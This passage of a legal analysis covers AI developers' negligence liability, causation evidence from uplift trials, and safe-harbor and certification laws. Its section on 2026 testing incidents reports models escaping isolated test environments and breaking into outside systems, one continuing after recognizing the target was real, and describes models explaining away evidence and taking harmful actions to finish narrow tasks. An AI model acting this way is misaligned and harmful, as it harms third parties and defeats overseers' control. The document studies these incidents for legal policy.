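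However, he thinks agreement is more likely for the most capable systems than it was for software in general, because they use similar methods and come from a small community. Since he wrote in 2024, developers have become more specific about some practices, though mostly about how to run a test safely rather than how to interpret it.

### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

Because breach can be hard to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim should be able to reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow this for some accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). He suggests defining such a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious legal wrong if a person did it or as conduct that violates a clear expectation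 of safety.

In the milder version of the proposal, the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves it was careful. Both rest on the idea that such a malfunction rarely happens unless the developer missed a serious danger it should have found, or knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

The strength of that inference depends on how often careful developers' models also malfunction. Suppose a careful developer's model malfunctions once in a billion uses and is used a million times a day. It then has a 31% chance of causing an incident in a year. If a careless developer's model malfunctions ten times as often, its chance is about 97%. In this example, the careless developer is only about three times as likely to have an incident in a year, so one incident is evidence of carelessness but falls well short of proof. That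 favors the milder version, in which the developer can respond with its test records. The plaintiff gets a hearing without expert measurements, and the developer has a reason to produce the records it holds.

Ramakrishnan accepts that under the proposal, plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate a company's internal decisions, because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Such investigations can alert the public to dangers. He expects many plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages.

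### The incentive not to investigate

The prospect of punitive damages can also discourage testing, since test records show what a company knew. Ramakrishnan argues that this is more worrying for AI than for most products. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods have the same incentive not to test, but regulators can order them to test or report hazards. AI developers face little such pressure, although they hold most of the expertise and information about their models.

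Failing to test can itself be negligent. Courts do not accept ignorance of a commonly used technique as an excuse, so a company that skips a test everyone else runs would be taking a considerable legal risk. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer publishes a model without adequately testing whether it might lead users to harm themselves, and a teenager is injured. He concludes that negligence law would ordinarily cover the case.

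The reply is weaker for unfamiliar dangers. If no standard test for a danger exists, testing for it can't be customary, and a plaintiff would have to persuade the jury that the company should have invented a test. To prove causation, the plaintiff would also have to show that the test would have found the flaw and changed what the company did, though courts sometimes relax this requirement. And a company that should have known of a danger usually owes less than one that knew and went ahead. A company still does best to find and fix a danger when the fix is cheap. The temptation not to look is strongest when the fix would be expensive, and then a purely self-interested company might run only the tests its competitors run.

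Most of the evidence that liability discourages research comes from toxic substances and other dangerous products, and nobody has measured the effect on AI companies. These companies test extensively, and some publish results that hurt them, but Ramakrishnan thinks relying on their goodwill is unwise. Among other options, he suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that causes harm without having hired competent, independent investigators. A court could apply that rule fairly easily because it would only have to determine whether the developer had hired such investigators. But he mainly concludes that liability cannot solve a problem it helps to create, and that governments need to require investigation in advance.

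### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a real escape like the imaginary one. Several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins by its models in July and a fourth in September. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside testing company's environment had left them connected.

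If one of the affected organizations sued Anthropic for negligence, its claim might fail before the court considered whether the company took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly enters someone's database, causing no tangible damage or data loss but forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He concludes that existing tort law offers no compensation. Choi is somewhat more encouraging for plaintiffs, noting that courts have made exceptions for data breaches. Better evaluations would not help plaintiffs overcome this obstacle.

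Foreseeability would be easier to establish. Van der Merwe and colleagues had described an escape from a test environment two years earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents partly to two tendencies that the company's earlier reports had described: explaining away inconvenient evidence, and taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A plaintiff would certainly use the company's evaluations, which had found the kind of behavior that later caused trouble.

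The plaintiff could also name the missing precautions, because Anthropic has listed measures that it says could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. These include checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs in real time and reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly. The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed until late July, yet the company found all three within a day of starting to look. That speed suggests that at least some of the precautions were a small burden compared with the possible harm, so a court could probably apply the Hand formula without a precise probability.

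In its defense, Anthropic could point out that an outside company had set up the environment. It also describes running models without their usual cyber safeguards as standard for this kind of test, but following custom is not a complete defense, and the company has acknowledged that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic has shifted its emphasis on whether the model or the test setup was mainly at fault, but a court would not have to decide that, because a developer has to take care over both.

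The malfunction doctrine would fit some of the incidents better than others. In one of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the model recognized that it had reached a real system and continued anyway. A person who did that might well be committing a crime. In another, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A person who had sincerely believed the exercise was simulated would have a much better excuse.

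OpenAI's case would be harder to judge because a developer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. The plaintiff would have to argue for additional barriers or closer monitoring, whose costs and benefits are less clear. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute is difficult for a different reason: the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Cutting off that access would have made the test safer but less realistic, so one drawback of the precaution would have been poorer information about the model.

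The incidents are already changing normal practice. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the models from the internet by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, state in the instructions which systems are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. But if other developers adopt these precautions, a company that ignores them before a future incident will find it much harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

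### What the Federal Trade Commission has demanded

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has begun gathering its own evidence. Curi (2026) first reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

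These are demands for evidence and do not establish that either company broke the law. The FTC also doesn't have to prove negligence. It can act against unfair practices, for which it must weigh consumers' injuries against the benefits, much as a court does with the Hand formula. It can also act against deceptive practices, for which it can compare what a company told its customers about safety with the company's records, without estimating how dangerous the models are.

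## Proving that an AI model made the difference to a harm

A victim who shows that a developer was careless must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. The basic test is but-for causation, which means that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness. If a criminal used a model to write a computer worm but could have written it just as well without it, the model was not a but-for cause of the damage. A but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause. The criminal's decision to attack is also a but-for cause, and the victim can sue over both.

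Ramakrishnan points out that the comparison has to isolate the effect of the breach. If the breach was a skipped safety test, for example, the model must have done the damage and the test must have been likely to change what the developer released. So a court may need to compare the released model both with no model and with the model a careful developer would have released.

The law also requires proximate cause, which limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. In a textbook example, a man who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on a friend's toe. Another person's crime can relieve the careless person of liability, though usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Courts can settle most questions of proximate cause by asking what was foreseeable. But-for causation is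 harder to settle that way because it depends on what would have happened without the conduct, which often requires numerical estimates.

### From "can it?" to "did it?"

Courts met the same difficulty in cases about drugs and chemicals, and they split causation into two questions. General causation is whether a substance can cause an illness, and specific causation is whether it caused this patient's illness. A worker with leukemia has to show that the solvent he breathed can cause leukemia and that it caused his.

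For AI misuse, an uplift trial is evidence of general causation, because it compares how often people succeed with a model and without it. Conversation logs and the traces left on an attacker's computer are evidence of specific causation. When the logs are missing or unclear, a plaintiff can try to infer specific causation from the evidence of general causation, using a formula from epidemiology.

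Let RR, the relative risk, be the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Imagine 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it. Give all of them the model and 150 succeed. About 100 of those would have succeeded anyway, so the model made the difference in 50 cases out of 150, or 33%. In general,

probability of causation = (rate with − rate without) / rate with = (RR − 1)/RR

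Here the relative risk (RR) is 1.5 and the probability that the model caused the harm is 33%, so a victim with no other evidence loses under the more-likely-than-not standard. If the model raises the rate from 10% to 25%, RR is 2.5 and the probability is 60%, so the victim wins. The threshold is an RR of 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied it in *Daubert*, a case about a morning-sickness drug, and required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts treat doubling as a useful guide rather than a requirement.

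Anthropic's warning threshold for biological uplift is also 2.0, but it applies to participants' scores on a task. A plan that scores twice as high may be no more likely to work if both plans contain a mistake that would make them fail, so the formula requires success rates.

It also assumes that the model never turned a success into a failure. Suppose the success rate again rises from 10% to 15%, but bad advice from the model causes 3 in every 100 attackers to fail when they would have succeeded alone. Then only 7 of the 15 successes would have happened anyway, and the probability of causation is 8/15, or 53%, so the victim now wins even though the two success rates are the same. An experiment can't directly show how many attackers failed because of the model, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it.

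The formula is also too favorable to the developer because it can miss the model's effects on timing and motive. If the model only brought an attack forward by a year, the formula may count the attack as one that would have happened anyway. And because a trial assigns its participants a task, it leaves out people who would never have attempted an attack without the model's encouragement.

### The choice of baseline

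"Without the model" can mean several things. In the invented cases below, the attacker's chance of success with the defendant's model is always 25%.

| What the attacker would have used instead | Success rate | RR | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 2.5 | 60% |
| The same model with the missing safeguard | 15% | 1.67 | 40% |
| A rival's model | 20% | 1.25 | 20% |
| An expert accomplice | 30% | 0.83 | None |

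Only the first comparison favors the victim, and uplift trials nearly always use it. In a negligence case, however, the second matches Ramakrishnan's requirement. Developers' policies also differ on the comparison. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk compares its model with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds don't specify a comparison. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that used another company's model, Kimi K3, as the baseline and found no statistically significant difference.

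A rival-model baseline is realistic, but if five companies carelessly release equally dangerous models, it lets each one argue that the attacker would have used one of the other four. The law doesn't normally excuse people for damage they did just because someone else was ready to do it. It is unsettled how far that principle helps a victim when a company's model only assisted the attacker.

### What the trials have found

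Early evidence on whether AI models help people plan biological attacks was thin. In a 2023 RAND trial, 15 teams planned such attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a model, and the quality of their plans did not differ significantly. Four larger studies appeared in 2026.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a trial by the research group Active Site in which novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested simulated cyberattacks for the UK AI Security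 Institute. The largest study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), came mainly from Amazon. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Result (95% interval) |
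|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet only | Finished the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; RR 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The same trial, pooled afterward | 153 | Internet only | Success on a typical task | RR 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Internet only | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | No AI | Completed the easiest of three attacks | 18 points higher for novices, 5 for technical participants; uplift generally not significant, no interval in the summary |
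| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Internet only | Experts' grades for written plans | Material uplift in one domain of four, by significance tests |

In the Active Site trial, slightly fewer people finished the core sequence with AI than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. But the trial doesn't show that the models made no difference. The pooled RR of 1.42 gives a probability of causation of 30%, with an interval from zero to 62%. Only nine people finished the core sequence. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

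A court should be careful with the figure of 4.16, even though it looks much stronger. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold gain on one test as their most extreme case, so the overall figure may be a ratio of odds rather than of success rates. An odds ratio of 4.16 could mean that AI raises the success rate from 10% to 32%, which gives a probability of causation of 68%, or from 40% to 73%, which gives only 46%. The assignment was also only partly random, because 10 of the 57 participants alternated between working with AI and without it.

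Calculating the probability of causation from Aguirre and colleagues' 18-percentage-point rise requires the underlying rates. A rise from 2% to 20% would give a probability of 90%, and a rise from 50% to 68% only 26%.

### Whether a trial fits the case

A lawsuit concerns a particular attacker, and few attackers resemble the average study participant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately by type of user, since lone novices, organized groups and insiders face different obstacles. It also warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work. The Active Site trial is therefore the closer match for a physical attack by a novice. None of the four studies measured experts working in a laboratory, so a plaintiff could not use an RR from any of them if the attacker were a trained biologist.

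The defendant's product may also differ from the one in the trial. The models in the Active Site trial ran without their safety filters. Amazon's model was an unreleased version. After the company retrained it and strengthened its filters, it no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. A victim of the released model would have trouble relying on the result for the unreleased version, except perhaps to show that Amazon knew of the danger. In the cyber trial, by contrast, half the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial's estimate includes some effect of safeguards.

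Trial results go out of date quickly. A senior author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) followed up the cyber trial in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* and found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. The earlier null result would badly mislead a jury considering an attack from mid-2026.

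A lawsuit allows more time than a product launch, so a plaintiff could in principle commission an experimental trial of the exact version involved, provided someone had kept it. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes versioned infrastructure for evaluations as one remedy. Cost is another obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, which might be worthwhile after a catastrophe but not for most single injuries.

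### Getting the evidence before a jury

Under Rule 702, the side offering an expert in federal court must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges have also asked whether others can test a method, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it.

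The Active Site trial would probably satisfy the requirement of a reliable method, because its researchers registered the plan in advance, assigned people at random and had the results judged blind. The dispute would be over applying that method to the facts of the case. A judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large, and the trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, while a case might involve a skilled attacker using a 2026 model. The judge could reasonably admit the trial on general causation but stop the expert from giving a probability for the particular attack. A benchmark score would be weaker evidence, because it has no comparison group and so yields no RR.

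A party might also offer a machine's conclusions with no expert to defend them, such as an AI system's analysis of thousands of chats. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment, which would hold such evidence to the reliability standards of Rule 702. Even if adopted, it could not take effect before December 2027. A plaintiff who offers the chats themselves to show what the model wrote mainly needs to prove that they are genuine. Neither rule binds state courts, which have their own tests for expert evidence.

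### Reconstructing what happened

When a model acts on its own, a complete log can nearly settle causation. The transcripts of the break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests record what the model did, and there was no human attacker who might have broken in anyway. When a person acts with a model's help, the log shows only what the model contributed, and the court still has to decide what the person would have done without that help.

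*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the Active Site trial using participants' chats and notebooks. On one design step, the original study had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill therefore probably came from bad advice, and newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If careful researchers can at first misread records this detailed, a court with a partial chat history should expect to make errors too.

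Experts can also use logs to replay an incident, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5. Suppose an expert replays a conversation 100 times up to the critical message. The model as released gives the harmful answer 80 times, and a version with the missing safeguard added gives it 20 times. By the same formula, the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the answer is (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. But a replay can't show how the person would have reacted to a better answer. If there is a 60% chance that he would then have done no harm, the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the harm is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, which is less likely than not even though each step is more likely than not.

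Whether logs exist depends largely on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record its use, but one that publishes the weights usually can't. Ramakrishnan sees a perverse incentive here, because publishing the weights is riskier and also makes causation harder to prove. Unlike strict liability, negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court may find the riskier release careless. Insurers could also improve the records by encouraging or requiring a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

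### The lawsuits over chatbots

The first lawsuits to test these questions concern suicide and killings. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, and in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

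Between August and December 2025, plaintiffs filed at least seven suits against OpenAI over suicides or homicides, six of them in California's state courts. They include *Raine*, in which a teenager's family alleges that OpenAI cut its safety evaluation short, and a suit on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son. OpenAI answered the *Raine* complaint in November 2025. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that courts had only started on the first major batch of such cases.

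The evidence on specific causation is unusually rich in these cases, and few victims of a toxic chemical have anything like it. A transcript can show whether a user mentioned suicide before the chatbot did, whether the chatbot urged him to get help, and how the conversation developed over months.

The evidence on general causation is weak. Nobody could ethically run a trial with suicide as the outcome, and comparing people who do and don't confide in chatbots is unreliable because troubled people may be more likely to confide in them. Suicide is also rare, which makes an effect harder to detect. If the yearly risk in some population were 1 in 1,000, a study would need about 23,500 people in each comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that risk.

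OpenAI's answer in *Raine* alleges that the teenager already had a mental illness. That would not be a complete defense, since an injury can have several but-for causes and a defendant is generally responsible for harming someone who was already vulnerable. But the allegation supports an argument that he would have died anyway. The family would have to rebut that argument with the transcripts and evidence from people who knew him, because no published relative risk fits a boy in his situation. The jury would be judging one person's case, much as juries did before anyone used relative risks.

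### Doctrines that relax the proof

Weil argues for strict liability partly because it would not require an injured person to connect the injury to a missing precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. For example, many courts presume that an injured person would have heeded a warning if the defendant had given one.

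Courts can also relax the causation requirement when the defendant's conduct was wrongful because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that this can be enough for a jury to find causation. The plaintiff then has to show that the risk rose, but not that it doubled, so the invented case in which the success rate went from 10% to 15% could reach a jury. Even the Active Site trial might help such a plaintiff a little, because its pooled analysis puts the probability that AI raised success at all at 85.5%. However, the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results, and it measures the effect of access to AI, not the effect of any breach.

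The loss-of-chance doctrine, which courts mostly confine to medical malpractice, compensates victims for a lost chance of avoiding harm. The usual method multiplies the damages for the full injury by how much the breach reduced that chance. If carelessness raised an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 15%, the victim's chance of avoiding harm fell by 5 percentage points, so a $10 million injury would bring $500,000. Multiplying the damages by the probability that the carelessness caused the injury, which is one third here, would instead bring $3.3 million. Under either method, the plaintiff no longer has to show that this probability exceeds 50%, but any error in the measured rates changes the award.

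Market-share liability helps a victim who can't tell whose product did the damage. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1980 for DES, a pregnancy drug that many companies made to the same formula, and let plaintiffs recover from each maker in proportion to its sales. It could be useful after an attack with an unidentified open-weight model. But unlike DES, AI models are not interchangeable. If one model has 60% of the relevant use and another has 40% but contributes to three times as many attacks per user, the first accounts for only a third of the attacks. To divide the damages fairly, a court would need to know each model's uplift as well as its share of use, including use by criminals.

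Of the ways to relax the requirement to prove causation, moving the burden of proof to the defendant needs the least measurement. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failures had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have testified to what happened. A victim could make the same argument against a developer that carelessly failed to keep logs. The EU has gone further and put presumptions of causation into its product liability law.

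In American negligence law, courts usually relax the proof of causation only when there is strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan therefore suspects that strict liability could hurt some victims, because judges with no finding of carelessness to justify leniency might demand better evidence of causation and dismiss more cases.

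## Granting legal protection for meeting an evaluation standard

Legislatures can also protect a developer that has met an evaluation standard. A safe harbor blocks certain claims if the developer meets stated conditions. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took care unless the victim shows otherwise. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls such offers a "carrot" for companies that accept audits or disclose information, and calls ordinary liability the "stick".

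American courts already treat meeting a regulation or recognized standard as evidence of care, but usually not as a complete defense, because regulations tend to set a minimum and a careful company might have done more. The victim can argue that the standard was too weak or didn't address the danger. Anyone who proposes more protection has to explain why this rule isn't enough.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a detailed case for this protection. Ball wrote the paper partly as a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI. He argues that under ordinary liability, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real standards for frontier AI, in whatever order cases arrived. Only about half the money that tort defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal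 scheme for vaccine injuries. He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable when a customer uses it for fraud.

The comparison to telephone companies is the weakest part of the argument. Under negligence law, a developer pays damages only if it omitted a reasonable precaution, and it can often recognize and refuse a dangerous request, which a telephone company can't. The point about uncertainty is stronger, because a developer today can't know which tests a jury will expect.

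### Which standard counts

A drafter who wants consistency can name an international standard. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers international standards because companies sell the same software everywhere. But these standards can take years to write.

A state can write its own standard instead. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to publish a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for best practice. Public officials would have been responsible for the choice of standard. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and everything else that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission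 in August 2026.

Ball would let private certifiers write the standards and compete, which allows faster changes and more experiments. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* takes a similar approach in more detail. A certifier would have to define an acceptable level of each risk, choose measurable outcomes that are "reasonable proxies" for it, and set baselines and targets. That could work for harms that happen often enough to count. Biological attacks are so rare that the proxy would have to be something like a test score.

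The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would give legal protection to developers that disclose certain information about their models. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and a model card describing the model's limitations and how it was tested. It would also have to tell professional users about known failures. A court could check most of this by reading documents, but a developer that accurately published poor results would still get the protection.

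The EU's AI Act uses standards for another purpose, which is to satisfy the regulator. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate that they meet their duties until harmonized standards are available. European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one gets a presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A developer that uses neither must show that it complies by other adequate means. (The Act's presumption that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk is a separate matter, since it decides which developers owe the extra duties.)

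The code is an official standard that calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but it defines the term only broadly, as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Following the code is therefore better evidence that a company has a process than that its model is safe.

### Who certifies

When SB 813 first came before the California Senate Judiciary Committee, its sponsor, Fathom, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The committee's analysts warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

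Ball proposes letting the government revoke a lax certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He calls this a "blunt instrument", and it might be too blunt to use. If only a few certifiers exist, revoking one license could end protection for several of the largest AI companies at once, including some that did nothing wrong.

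The enacted version of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. A developer may pay its verifier a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. A verifier may still be influenced by the hope of repeat business. Shortly before the bill passed, the Business Software Alliance complained that the bill did not require verifiers to have minimum experience or outside validation of their methods.

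Some states are requiring AI audits before the auditing profession has matured. Illinois SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but industry groups had told California legislators that comprehensive standards for AI audits did not exist. The Illinois law also weakens a main argument for safe harbors. Ball would offer companies legal protection to persuade them to accept oversight, but a state that requires audits has less need to persuade them.

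In late 2026, the outsiders with the most access to frontier models are embedded assessors, who work inside a developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them, although it could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report that month. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

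In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described its agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These terms suit research better than certification. The companies agreed to them voluntarily, METR works with both companies, and no court has to defer to the assessors' conclusions. If a favorable report brought legal protection, a redaction could remove the detail that a victim needs to challenge the certificate, and a delay could let a company claim protection while serious criticism was still unpublished. A statute could reduce both problems by giving the court the unredacted report and withholding protection until the assessor has published.

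Anthropic has proposed going further than its own arrangement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would require independent evaluation by law and let evaluators publish criticism of the developer's conduct during the review. It also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

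### Which claims the protection covers

Ball would protect certified developers only when someone else misuses a model. The reasoning is that a developer controls its own tests but not its customers. A developer would stay liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, so the break-ins during the cyber tests of 2026 would probably fall outside his safe harbor, which would also leave consumer protection and civil rights law unchanged. However, misuse includes some of the largest harms a model could contribute to, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and these are among the hardest to estimate from tests.

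The RISE Act would protect developers from a different group of claims, those that arise when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The argument for this protection is that the professional is trained to check the output and remains responsible for the advice. This argument is weaker if the professional can't realistically detect the error.

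Ohio's bill ties the protection most closely to the evaluation. It would protect a developer only against claims arising from risks for which a licensed verifier had checked its model. A certificate for child safety would not help a developer in a lawsuit over a cyberattack. This limit makes sense because passing a test is no reason to excuse a developer from liability for a danger the test didn't cover.

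### Absolute protection or a presumption

The original SB 813 would have granted almost full immunity. If a certifier had approved a model, anyone sued over an injury it caused could have defeated the claim unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee's analysts gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but deploys the cars anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would have been unable to recover anything from the company or the developer.

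In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace this with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it would have overcome it. Victims already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have changed very little.

Ohio's presumption is much harder to rebut than California's, though both are called "rebuttable". The victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or failing to disclose a newly identified risk, and that this caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness is not listed. Suppose a jury thinks it 60% likely that a developer was careless, and the other elements of the claim are clear. The victim would win an ordinary negligence case and would have won under California's presumption too.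 She would lose in Ohio unless the carelessness also involved listed misconduct and she could prove that to the higher standard.

Ball considers a compromise in which the safe harbor covers only harms below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer would get either a presumption in its favor or no protection. This would preserve some deterrence against catastrophes, but the court would have to know the size of the harm before deciding which rule applied. Ball accepts that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

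The version of SB 813 that became law on September 9, 2026 contains neither immunity nor a presumption. If someone sues over harm caused by a developer's AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is roughly the ordinary rule. The wording covers such an audit whatever its result, so a victim might be able to use one that found problems.

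The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill did not say who identifies these standards, and that companies would feel pressure to buy audits defensively. Under the law, failing to meet a standard can't by itself create liability, but a plaintiff could still argue that skipping an audit is some evidence of carelessness.

### Presumptions in the victim's favor

Other legislators have used presumptions to help the injured person. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 8052, 2026) resembles the bill that Weil helped to design. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and no test can establish whether a model has one. Under H 8052, the court would ask whether a person who acted the same way would have had that intention. If so, the court would presume that the AI system had it too, and the developer would have to persuade the jury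 otherwise. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A08833* describes a bill that also combines strict liability with presumptions about an AI system's mental state.

The Rhode Island bill also has a safe harbor, which would protect a developer from liability if it proved that its system met the standard of care for people who do the same job. An AI system that gives medical advice, for example, would have to do what a reasonable doctor would have done. The court would judge what the system did in that case, so a certificate or benchmark score would matter little. The comparison is harder for jobs that no person does, such as holding a million private conversations a day.

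The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than any of these American bills in one respect, because it is already law. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Several rules make this easier:

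- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
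- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this option. A company that relies on this defense will need good evidence about what testing could have found.

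Following the AI Act's Code of Practice is not a defense under the directive. Complying with legal requirements protects a company from liability only if those requirements caused the defect. In the EU, a developer can therefore use a standard to satisfy the regulator, but victims can still argue that the product was unsafe.

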